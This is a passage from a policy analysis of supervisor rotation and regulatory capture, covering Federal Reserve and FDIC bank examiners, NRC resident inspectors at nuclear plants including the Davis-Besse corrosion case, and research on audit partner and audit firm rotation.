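Another check is vetting, in which other officials question a team's conclusions before they become final. When GAO studied the process in 2017, the team sent its material to a system-wide committee about two weeks before a meeting where the team lead or a senior colleague presented the proposed ratings and answered questions. The operating committee, made up of senior officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks, made the final decision on what to tell the bank, including its rating, and could reject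 the team's changes.

Under this system, a lead could not alone give a favoured bank a good rating, but could leave something out. Committee members who have never worked at the bank can challenge a weak argument more easily than they can notice that one is missing.

Examiners lower down may know what is missing, so it matters whether they can report it to someone other than their manager. A 2016 review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, summarised by GAO, found that none of the four Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms had a formal way for examiners to report a divergent view. In August 2017 the Federal Reserve launched a program for reporting such views and planned a channel outside the normal chain of command at each Reserve Bank. Teams also had to include a slide on disagreements in their annual presentation. Employees had told the inspector general they doubted that such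 channels would be independent of management or that anyone would act on their reports, and the New York Fed's firing of Carmen Segarra is unlikely to have reassured them.

Officials told GAO that they were increasingly moving staff out of the banks' premises, partly to reduce cultural capture. Examiners who work off site have fewer chances to befriend a bank's managers, but also fewer chances to notice that a department has emptied out or that two managers are no longer speaking. The trade-off is much the same as with rotation, though moving off site affects the whole team at once and the team keeps its knowledge of the bank.

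### How well the checks worked

The four Reserve Banks applied these policies unevenly. The Board's 2015 review found that Boston and San Francisco held vetting sessions and recorded the discussions and decisions. In New York and Richmond, some findings lacked enough documented support, and the reviewers could not tell how fully the teams had considered dissenting opinions. A committee in Washington might then receive a finding without learning that some examiners had argued for a harsher one.

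The atmosphere also varied between teams in the same building. The inspector general found that some New York managers gave very detailed orders, required little documentation and forbade staff to deal with the bank unless a manager was present, while others encouraged open discussion. In GAO's focus groups, several New York examiners and some managers said the atmosphere depended on the head of the team, and two staff members said the problems found in 2016 continued.

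These complaints strengthen the case for rotating leads in particular. If one person decides whether a dozen others feel free to object, replacing that person can change the team's behaviour while preserving most of its knowledge. But the successor may be just as controlling, and a five-year limit also removes good managers. The New York, Richmond and San Francisco Reserve Banks addressed the problem more directly by judging managers partly on whether they encouraged and used the views of junior staff.

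The Reserve Banks also fixed some of their documentation problems. New York introduced a standard form for vetting and created a chief of staff post to help examiners meet the documentation requirements. Richmond required a scribe at each session to record changes and disagreements. Several people GAO interviewed in New York thought record-keeping had improved.

GAO also criticized the Federal Reserve more broadly for not managing the risk of capture across the whole program. The Reserve Banks' risk officers each covered only one Reserve Bank and could not see confidential supervisory information. The Board could have looked across all four Reserve Banks, but it began developing a system for managing its risks only in January 2017. GAO made six recommendations. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with them, but described work under way to address them.

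### The FDIC's case managers

GAO returned to bank supervision after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve supervised the first and the FDIC the second. Both agencies had identified many problems, some as early as 2018, but had not taken enforcement action to make the banks fix them. For its 2024 report, GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC about how they decide to escalate a written concern. It found that the three agencies had different rules about which examiners must rotate.

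| Agency | Post | Limit at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Central point of contact at a large bank | Generally 5 years |
| OCC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a small bank | 2 examinations in a row |
| FDIC | Case manager | None |

The FDIC assigns dedicated staff to its larger or riskier banks, of which there were 55 in March 2024. Each of these banks also has a case manager in a regional office, who is the bank's primary point of contact, coordinates all communication with it, reviews the examination reports and draws up programs to correct the bank's weaknesses. The FDIC's rotation rule applies to people who have broad, continuing and lead responsibility for examining a bank, deal routinely with its staff and have a presence on site. Case managers visit only for occasional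 meetings, so the FDIC treats them as exempt.

Whether examiners work on site is a poor test of how close they are to a bank, since people can build a long relationship over the telephone. If the FDIC moved its examiners out of the banks, as the Federal Reserve has been doing, the same wording might exempt them too.

GAO interviewed the teams at four FDIC-supervised banks and found some evidence that case managers and other managers were misusing their positions. Examiners at two of the banks said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without the examiners' input. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings were missing until seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners at two banks also described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate. OCC examiners, by contrast, could not recall their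 office overruling their findings.

Not all of this looks like capture. One FDIC team complained that management had added a violation to a report without explanation or supporting evidence, which would not have helped the bank. Overall, the complaints are better evidence that managers acted without consultation than that they protected banks. Four banks are also too few to show how common the problem was.

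The FDIC objected that GAO had relied on individual examiners' accounts without considering other people's views or related documents. GAO answered that it had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation. It could not share the details with FDIC management, so it asked managers follow-up questions instead. Anonymity was a reasonable way to get candid answers, but it left the FDIC unable to rebut specific accounts.

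The FDIC mainly argued that case managers help protect against capture because they check the work of examiners, who spend far more time with the bank. GAO had accepted this argument in a 2020 report. The FDIC added that it had other controls and that neither the Federal Reserve nor the OCC has a comparable post. GAO replied that its 2020 report had considered whether examiners might be captured, and that new evidence gave reason to ask the same about case managers.

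An official in a regional office who strikes out a finding may be protecting the bank or correcting an examiner's mistake. A recorded meeting would help show which, because the official would have to give a reason in front of the people who wrote the finding. Rotation would not help with this, so recorded meetings are probably the more valuable of the two reforms. GAO recommended them for the larger banks, and the FDIC generally agreed.

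There is still a good case for rotating the case managers. If the examiner in charge changes every five years and the case manager stays for fifteen, the case manager becomes the person who remembers the bank's history and whose goodwill the bank has most reason to cultivate. The FDIC could stagger the rotations so that the two posts never change hands at the same time. GAO recommended only that the FDIC "consider" requiring rotation, and limited this to the larger banks after the FDIC commented on its draft. It has since repeated the recommendation in a letter quoted by Starling Insights, a publication on financial supervision, arguing that rotation would help make escalation decisions independent and evidence-based.

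GAO did not claim that a long-serving case manager caused Signature's failure. The Federal Reserve was slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank despite its rotation policy. It started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. New staff would have faced the same lack of enforceable rules on bank governance and risk management that GAO thought might have contributed to the delay.

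### Testing whether rotation works

GAO bases its argument for rotation on principles of internal control, chiefly that an agency should limit the influence of any one employee. Its 2024 report does not compare the results of long and short tours. The OCC also values rotation as training, since examiners learn more from seeing several banks than from seeing one.

The nearest thing to an experiment comes from state-chartered banks, which are supervised by both a state agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. At many of them, state and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this alternation to compare the two. Because the schedule is fixed, a troubled bank does not get federal examiners more often than a healthy one, and researchers can compare the same bank under state and federal examiners. Both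 use the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks failed more often where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. It linked the gap in leniency to how much weight regulators gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in their resources.

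This is good evidence that a bank's rating depends on who examines it, and it supports bringing in a second agency, or at least people from outside the usual team. But the study compares agencies rather than lengths of tour, because each turn replaces one organisation with another that has different priorities and a different budget. If the same federal examiner and the same state examiner returned to a bank at each of their agency's turns for ten years, the study would still find a difference between the agencies, even though neither examiner had been replaced.

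A test of the five-year rule would have to stay within one agency and compare a lead examiner's first year at a bank with the fifth, and then with the successor's first. The Federal Reserve is well placed to run this test because its fixed limit makes lead examiners leave for reasons unrelated to the bank's condition. If a new lead reports fewer problems than the old one, the newcomer may be missing things. If the new lead reports more, the old one may have been too lenient, or the newcomer may not yet understand the bank. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check which findings later proved important.

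### Staff cuts and new priorities since 2025

The Federal Reserve has also been cutting supervision staff, and on 29 October 2025 it sent officials a memo that significantly reduced how closely examiners scrutinise banks, as Smith and Cowley (2025) reported in the New York Times. The changes follow the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision. According to GRC Report's *Federal Reserve Outlines Major Shift in Supervisory Operating Principles*, the Federal Reserve told staff in the memo to intervene earlier, to focus on material financial risks and not to continue a practice merely because it was long established.

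A serious argument for this is that an examiner following up on dozens of minor problems has less time to press a bank on the one that could make it fail. The Federal Reserve issued 6,866 supervisory concerns between January 2018 and May 2023, and GAO estimated that more than a quarter took over two years to close. Silicon Valley Bank received many written concerns, but the Federal Reserve was too slow to take stronger action. GAO and the memo agree that supervisors need to act quickly.

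GAO wants regulators to act on poor governance and risk management before these damage a bank's capital. An examiner told to focus on material financial risk might reasonably drop such weaknesses, because they can look like mere paperwork while a bank is profitable. Whether the two aims conflict depends largely on how strictly supervisors read the word "material". Critics quoted by Smith and Cowley fear that the cuts and looser oversight will leave supervisors less able to spot a crisis in advance.

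None of this amounts to capture on its own. The new priorities come from an official with the authority to set them, and under the strict test that Carpenter and Moss proposed, a critic would have to show that the banks' own actions brought them about. Whatever the motive, though, examiners who lose their jobs take their knowledge of a bank out of the agency altogether. A five-year limit on leads also becomes more disruptive as teams shrink, because fewer colleagues stay behind to teach the new lead.

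The Federal Reserve's written procedures date from before the memo. It published the first of its staff manuals in December 2025, with revisions still to come, according to RegAlert's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes First Staff Manual* (2025). In the Federal Reserve Board's May 2025 version, managers have to start the knowledge-transfer template only if the program intends to fill the vacancy and the new job overlaps with the old one. When the Federal Reserve abolishes a post, nobody has to write down what its last holder knew, even though someone else will have to supervise the same bank. Requiring the template from everyone who leaves would take each person a few hours.

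## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The Federal Reserve has been moving examiners out of banks, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, still keeps inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. These resident inspectors have offices at the plant and live nearby, but each may stay for only a fixed number of years. The NRC has changed that limit five times, most recently in September 2025, when it raised the limit from seven years to ten. Some advocates of placing evaluators inside AI companies cite the program as a model. Its worst known failure was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid ate most of the way through a reactor's lid while resident inspectors worked on the site.

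### Why the NRC moved inspectors to the plants

Until 1978 all inspectors worked from regional offices and travelled to the plants. NRC staff wrote in 1977 that inspectors had so little time at the plants that they had to place considerable confidence in the operator's records. A trial that began in 1974 had stationed two inspectors close to the plants they covered, and the staff thought this made better use of the inspectors' time. The staff then compared five arrangements, ranging from keeping the existing visits to having an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day, and recommended full-time inspectors on site.

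The best history of the program is *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* by Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director. The first 20 residents started in the 1978 fiscal year, before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Congress soon worried that one person might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and might lose their objectivity through daily contact with its staff. The NRC replied that specialists from its regional offices would supply the expertise residents lacked. To protect residents' objectivity, it promised to choose experienced people, keep them in frequent contact with their supervisors and limit each tour to three years. It also wanted at least two residents at every operating site, but could not yet afford them.

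By late 2024 there were 119 residents at 57 locations, according to the NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies. Federal regulations require the company running a plant to give them free office space and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. On an ordinary day, the NRC says, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators work. Over a week they also watch tests of safety equipment, such as the diesel generators that supply emergency power, and read the company's own reports of problems.

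### The objectivity rules

Apart from the tour limit, most of the rules meant to keep residents objective are in *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, an NRC manual chapter last revised in March 2025. It defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the operator, in personal and working relationships. It does not list prohibited friendships, and such a list would be hard to enforce in a small town where the plant is a large employer.

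Supervisors must talk to their residents several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year where practicable, and record a judgement of their objectivity in the annual review. They check, for example, whether an inspector verifies what the operator says, and how the plant's staff react to the inspector's questions. Every resident must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. This lets residents compare their own plant with another and gives the other plant a fresh inspector.

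Senior officials from the regional office should visit each plant at least every two years and ask its managers what they think of the NRC's work. This can expose an inspector who is rude or wrong, but it also gives managers a regular opportunity to complain about a strict inspector, and inspectors know this. The NRC gives inspectors some protection by requiring officials to check such complaints before acting on them.

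Under the NRC's financial rules, certain employees may not own securities in companies on an annual list of nuclear businesses. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that 11 employees had admitted within the past year to holding prohibited securities. Its completed investigations found no evidence that they had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell the securities.

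### From three years to ten

The NRC has changed the tour limit mostly because of housing costs, budgets and vacancies, and rarely because of anything it had learned about inspectors' objectivity.

| Year | Maximum tour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
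| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and experience for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

When GAO studied the early limits in 1983, the NRC had not yet made anyone move, because it feared that many residents would resign. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* put the average loss from a forced move at $7,700, since federal allowances did not cover the full cost. GAO also found that residents typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. It thought there were better ways to protect objectivity than a time limit, and the NRC dropped the limit.

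Four years later the NRC brought it back. Managers wanted a "fresh and vigorous look" at each plant, and wanted residents to take their experience back to the regional offices and headquarters. The second reason is a good one, since an inspector who never leaves one plant is of little help to the others. Callan wrote in 1997 that the five-year policy appeared to have helped keep residents objective, but he offered no measurement of this.

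The NRC raised the limit from five years to seven to save money on moves. Suspending the five-year policy for two years was projected to save $1.75 million, and the NRC planned to treat the suspension as a pilot. In August 1998, well before a pilot could have shown much, the Commission decided to give all current residents the option of seven years. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) gave the reason as "the realities of the budget situation".

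The latest increase was meant to make recruitment easier. When voting for ten-year tours, Hanson (2025) explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that seven-year tours made the posts hard to fill because they forced residents and their families to move. The Commission's decision, which its secretary recorded that September (Safford, 2025), also lets residents telework full time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so they need not move straight away. The Commission also opened the job to applicants from the physical sciences as well as engineers, and told staff to assess later whether the changes had worked.

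Each extension of residents' tours adds less site knowledge than the one before. If a resident takes 18 months to learn a plant (the midpoint of GAO's estimate), learning takes up half of a three-year tour, 30% of a five-year tour, 21% of a seven-year tour and 15% of a ten-year tour. Going from three years to five was therefore a large gain, but going from seven to ten adds little, so the case for ten years has to be based on recruitment.

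The NRC supported that case with the comparison of agencies, which found that none of the others worried about their employees' objectivity. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees government nuclear weapons sites, had abolished its tour limit in 2022 to keep posts filled. Most of the Department of Energy's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The comparison is useful on recruitment but almost no use on capture, because only the Department of Agriculture's food inspectors do a similar job at private firms. The two nuclear bodies oversee work at government facilities, and the diplomats and naval investigators in the comparison do not inspect companies. The food inspectors have no tour limit, though most move to other posts in the department after four years.

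The limit also became less firm in 2024, when the NRC began allowing senior managers to give an inspector more than one tour at the same plant, even with no other job in between. Two consecutive ten-year tours would cover most of a career. The agency's inspector general examined a complaint about a resident who had served at one plant, held other NRC posts, and then become resident at the same company's plant next door. The complaint alleged that the inspector had spent the years in between working on matters involving the company. The inspector general found only that one of the posts had involved dealings with the company that might have given that appearance. The second tour broke no rule, but the inspector general found the guidance inconsistent because the NRC had kept its seven-year limit while allowing consecutive tours. The objectivity chapter stated the seven-year maximum in its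 2013 edition but gives no maximum in its 2025 edition.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, on the shore of Lake Erie, has a reactor whose cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, known as the vessel head, and the control rods move up and down through them. Some of the nozzles cracked, and the leaking water left boric acid on the head, where it slowly dissolved the steel. In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about six inches deep. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

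There had been signs for years. From 1999, filters on the plant's radiation monitors kept clogging with boric acid and rust, and staff had to change them far more often than usual. During a shutdown in the spring of 2000, company staff photographed rust-coloured deposits flowing from openings around the head. Boric acid is white, so the rust had to come from corroding steel.

In a 2004 report, GAO concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The NRC's own lessons-learned task force, in its September 2002 report, thought the damage could have been prevented. It blamed the company for neglecting safety problems, and both the industry and the NRC for failing to follow up what they knew from other plants. These reviews attribute the residents' failure mainly to what they did not understand or report,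 not to friendship with the plant's managers.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked general expertise in boric acid corrosion. The NRC knew the danger by 1988, when it asked the operators of all pressurized water reactors to show that they had programs for preventing such corrosion. An inspector who had worked at Turkey Point in Florida, where leaking boric acid corroded a reactor head in 1987, might have known at once what the deposits meant, but a few more years at Davis-Besse would not necessarily have taught a resident this. Rotation and visits from specialists can both spread this kind of experience. A long tour would have helped in a different way, by letting an inspector remember how seldom the filters used to need changing.

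Resident inspectors nationwide were generally not new to their plants when those at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion. In November 2001, the median resident below senior rank had been at their site for 3.2 years, according to NRC figures, longer than in any of the following four years. The national median is weak evidence about the particular inspectors at Davis-Besse, but it does not support the idea that short tours caused the failure.

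Staffing elsewhere in the NRC probably mattered more. The regional office was busy with other plants that had worse problems. GAO found that the NRC inspected the plant less often and asked fewer questions because it considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer. This may have been mild cultural capture, or a sensible way to divide scarce inspectors based on a wrong belief. Either way, the belief extended well beyond the two inspectors on site, so replacing them would not have corrected it.

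Headquarters made the most controversial decision. In August 2001, after inspections at another plant had found dangerous cracks in nozzles, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. In December 2002, the agency's inspector general concluded that staff had made this decision largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy, and that they had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the finding. GAO later found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision and had used a flawed risk estimate, and that even this estimate was above the level of risk the agency normally accepted.

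The decision comes closer to capture than anything the residents did. FirstEnergy asked for a delay and got most of it, which satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss's strict test. But one decision does not show a repeated pattern, and the delay added less than seven weeks to corrosion that had gone on for years. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the head. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements.

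Tour limits for resident inspectors do not apply to senior NRC officials. In August 2019, industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fire hazard. A manager stopped the experiments the same day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, and repeating the work cost about $377,000. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that undocumented contacts with outsiders had influenced the decision. It did not find that the managers had acted for private gain, and the objections to the test procedures may have been sincere. Public notice of the meeting, which NRC rules required for such a discussion, would have protected independence here more than rotating an inspector.

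### Vacancies and short tours

Many residents leave long before their limit. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, senior residents had been on site for an average of 2.1 years and other residents for 1.4, according to Callan's figures. If everyone served the full five years and arrivals were spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5 years.

Thirty-nine resident inspectors left the program in fiscal year 1997, about 22% of the total and twice the rate of three years earlier. Of these, 22 took other jobs in the NRC and 17 left the agency, including one who retired. Advertisements for the vacancies drew almost no applicants from inside the NRC. The agency sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, to finish qualifying on the job. A longer maximum tour would not have kept inspectors who were leaving early, though it might have attracted people who did not want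 to move their families again.

The NRC also reduced the number of posts. Its old "N+1" policy gave each site one more resident than it had reactors. In January 2000 a divided Commission relaxed the policy, so a plant with two reactors would have two residents instead of three. Public Citizen, a campaign group, estimated that this cut the number of on-site inspectors by about 20%. Davis-Besse has one reactor and was entitled to two residents under either policy, so the change does not explain what happened there. But at larger plants it left one fewer colleague to teach a newcomer or question a resident's judgement.

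More recent figures show some improvement, but the NRC still has trouble filling posts. Most plants have only two inspectors, so one vacancy halves the team. In 2024 the Commission ordered yearly reports on turnover, applicants, extended tours and temporary cover (Safford, 2024). By June 2025 the agency was under a hiring freeze with limited exceptions, and was advertising for senior residents at seven sites. Aird (2026) reported in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing during the year, an improvement on previous years.

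### Fewer visitors from outside

In 2026 the NRC also revised its routine inspections, following a review prompted by a 2024 law and a presidential order to reform the agency. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, says in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that the new program and earlier reforms cut direct inspection by about 40%, leaving more than 1,200 hours a year. The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's better performance, newer technology and changes in risk. It is keeping two residents at each plant, but they will take over some work from regional teams, which will become smaller and visit less often.

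One of the reduced inspections covers how well a company finds and fixes its own problems. The Commission told staff to carry it out every three years, with two fewer people and a narrower scope. This inspection should catch failures like the one at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy's staff had recorded the rust-coloured deposits but the company had not dealt with the cause.

The NRC has also raised the threshold for writing up a problem, so it expects fewer findings of very low safety significance. This will spare inspectors paperwork on trivial faults, but a fault such as a clogged filter may no longer be trivial if it keeps happening. Since 2005 the NRC has stressed that inspectors should not track or chart minor issues, presumably to keep them focused on serious ones. An inspector who has spent eight years at a plant may well remember a recurring fault, but under these rules is less likely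 to leave a successor any record of it. The NRC's formal handover process for residents could include a short list of recurring minor faults with little extra work.

An inspector stationed permanently at a plant can see things that the operator's records leave out, and limiting the inspector's tour ensures that someone else eventually looks at the same plant. Tours can now last up to ten years, so the next inspector may arrive too late to catch a problem like the one at Davis-Besse, which developed in less time than that. The NRC therefore needs visiting inspectors during a tour more than it did when the limit was five years, but it is sending fewer of them. The week that residents spend at another site each year is the cheapest way to provide some of these visits. In 2025 the NRC rated itself red, its worst grade, on "objectivity through diverse experience" among residents, and attributed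 the rating to the government shutdown.

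## Company auditors: changing the partner or changing the firm

Researchers know far more about rotation in company auditing than in banking or nuclear safety. An auditor is an outside accountant who checks whether a company's published accounts are fair. Listed companies need an audit every year, so one country can provide thousands of cases, while the NRC has resident inspectors at fewer than 60 sites. Audit firms record who led each audit and for how long. Many mistakes also become public eventually, because a company that finds a serious error in its old accounts has to issue a correction, called a restatement.

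Auditors also differ from bank examiners and resident inspectors because the company they check pays them. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient besides familiarity, so if long relationships weaken oversight anywhere, they should weaken it in auditing.

### The American and European rules

An audit firm puts one partner in charge of each audit. A rotation rule can require a new partner from the same firm, or a new firm. The United States requires only a change of partner, while the European Union requires both.

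Partner rotation in the United States predates the Enron scandal, which made it famous. In the 1970s, the accountants' professional body told lead partners at many firms to give up a client after seven years and not return for at least two, according to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017). Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and overstated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?*, by Firth, Rui and Wu, traces the international concern about auditor independence to this affair.

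Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which cut the limit to five years. The limit applies to both the lead partner and the review partner, a second partner who checks the lead's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also required both to stay off the audit for the next five years. Large audit firms supported the aim but often asked for a shorter break. Critics pointed out that a partner could spend a short break as the client's "relationship partner" and then return to lead the audit.

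The EU adopted its rules in 2014, and most of them have applied since June 2016. Regulation 537/2014 limits an audit firm to ten years at any "public-interest entity", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or 24 if two or more firms then audit it jointly. In exceptional cases the national authority can add two more years.

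| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner's maximum | 5 years | 7 years |
| Partner's time-out | 5 years | 3 years |
| Audit firm's maximum | None | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 |
| Audit firm's time-out | None | 4 years |

A tender makes a company consider rival firms, but the existing auditor can win it. Where a member state allows the full extension, a firm can therefore keep a client for two decades, so the rotation requirement is mild.

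The EU regulation also tries to preserve knowledge of the audited company. Audit firms must rotate their senior staff gradually, person by person. When a new firm takes over, the old one must give it access to earlier reports to the company's audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor. These are sensible precautions, and the New York Fed's JPMorgan team lacked the gradual turnover in 2011. But the company must change firms when the time limit runs out, and this replaces the whole senior team at once, which the regulation forbids an audit firm to do itself.

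### The American proposal of 2011

The US considered limiting audit firms' tenure before the EU adopted a limit. On 16 August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB 2011), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, asked for comments on limiting how long an audit firm could keep a client. Its chairman, James Doty (2011), argued in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* that the largest firms' long association with their major clients needed attention. He saw firm rotation as a counterweight to the "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The journal article *Auditor Rotation* reports that eight years of evidence from inspections also led the board to consider further steps.

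Changing the partner does not address this conflict, because the next partner works for the same firm, which still wants the fee. In the sample that Gipper and colleagues studied, the median client paid about $1.35 million a year. A firm that expects to keep such a client for another ten years risks losing $13.5 million in fees if it disputes the accounts, compared with $2.7 million if the law will remove it in two years. A limit therefore reduces the motive for leniency but doesn't eliminate it, because the firm may still hope to return after its time-out or to sell the company other services.

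Opponents of compulsory firm rotation focused on cost and lost knowledge. Armanino, an accounting firm, reported that the accountants' professional body had cited a GAO estimate that rotation could raise audit costs by more than 20% in the first year. It also mentioned research in which audit quality suffered in the first two years after a change of auditor. But most changes of audit firm in the US, apart from those forced by Arthur Andersen's collapse, were the choice of the company or the auditor, and such changes often happen when something is already wrong. PCAOB board member Jay Hanson (2011) urged caution in a statement on the *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*.

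The PCAOB planned a public discussion for March 2012, and any rule would have needed the SEC's approval (Gibson Dunn, 2011). By the time the EU published its rules in 2014, the PCAOB had dropped the subject after resistance from legislators (Tysiac, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*). The proposal failed for political reasons, so its failure is not evidence about whether firm rotation would have worked.

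### Why tenure and audit quality are hard to connect

Nobody can see how good an audit was, so researchers use indirect signs. The most common is a company's accruals, the part of its reported profit that does not match cash received or paid. A company that delivers $5 million of goods in December and expects payment in March counts the sale in December, minus an estimate of the amount customers will never pay. Managers who want to report a higher profit can make that estimate more optimistic. Researchers estimate the accruals a company of that kind would normally have and treat the rest, called discretionary accruals, as possible manipulation that the auditor let through. The measure is crude, because an unusual year also produces unusual accruals. Restatements are firmer evidence of error, but they happen only if someone discovers the error.

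Even with a perfect measure, comparing long and short relationships can mislead, because auditors and clients choose each other. For example, 100 well-run companies might each keep their auditor for 15 years, while 100 troubled ones change auditors every three years, because cautious auditors drop them or because they dismiss strict ones. The troubled companies will have more errors whoever audits them, so a researcher who pools all 200 will find fewer errors under long-serving auditors, even if length of service makes no difference. The bias can also go the other way, if managers who want lenient treatment keep an auditor who provides it.

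Partners' tenures have the same problem. Gipper and colleagues found that 38% of partner changes in their US sample happened before the five-year limit. Some of these changes had ordinary causes, such as retirement or promotion. But in the year before an unexplained early change, clients were more likely to have published accounts that later needed correcting, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit. Audit firms apparently remove some partners when an audit goes badly, so a short tenure can be the result of a bad audit rather than its cause.

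Better studies concentrate on changes that the law forced, because neither side chose when they happened. They also compare each company with itself in other years. In simplified form, Gipper and colleagues estimated

quality = *b* × (partner's year on the audit) + company effect + year effect + firm-tenure effect + other factors.

The company effect absorbs everything about a company that stays the same, such as a habit of careful bookkeeping. The year effect absorbs events such as a recession, and the firm-tenure effect absorbs how long the audit firm has had the client. With these held constant, *b* measures the change in quality associated with each extra year of the partner's tenure.

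These adjustments changed the result. In the simplest version, which compared companies within an industry, discretionary accruals fell as the partner's tenure grew. This link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the audit firm's own rating of the client's risk, more detail about the client's business and the effect of firm tenure. It became smaller still when they compared each company only with itself, and was practically zero in the strictest version, which used total accruals. The simplest version alone would have suggested that experience improves audits, but much of the pattern came from differences between clients.

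### When the partner changes

The final version of this research, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), is the strongest evidence on the American rule. Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB records on more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 2,385 partner changes forced by the five-year limit. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners approached the limit, and there was little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. The study was large enough to detect small effects. According to the 2017 draft, it would have picked up a change in total accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets for each year of a partner's tenure, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion of assets.

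Companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change of partner, which was the one sign that new partners took a fresh look. A restatement announced in those years usually concerns accounts that the previous partner approved, so the new partner can question them without admitting a mistake. But the accounts from the new partner's own first two years were no less likely to contain misstatements, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). New partners may therefore have helped to uncover old errors without preventing new ones.

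The audit firms' reviews of their own work are a little less reassuring about long tenures. Major faults appeared in 8.8% of the audits reviewed, and the 2017 draft estimated that this rate rose by 0.8 percentage points with each year of the partner's tenure. From the first year to the fifth, that would add about three points, a substantial increase on 8.8%. The estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.093), and the authors advise caution. They also ran many tests, one or two of which would probably give such a result by chance. Still, the evidence of no deterioration over five years is much more precise for accruals than for faults in the audit work itself.

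In a smaller American study based on public documents, Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings for statements that a partner had left because of the five-year limit, and added some cases from SEC correspondence. They found 171 such changes between 2003 and 2019, and compared the accounts one and two years before each change with those one and two years after it. CPA Practice Advisor reports that quality did not fall as the limit approached and did not clearly improve after the change. Misstatements may have become more common under the new partner, possibly because the new partner knew less about the client, but the evidence for this is weak because there were few cases and few misstatements among them. Companies that mention a change of partner in their filings may also be unusual.

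Results from China are more favourable to rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments are a more direct measure than accruals because they record what the auditor did. They were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A fresh look could explain the increase in the first year but not the one in the last, when the same partner was still in charge. A departing partner has a reason to put the files in order because a successor will soon read them, and the client has less to offer that partner in return for leniency.

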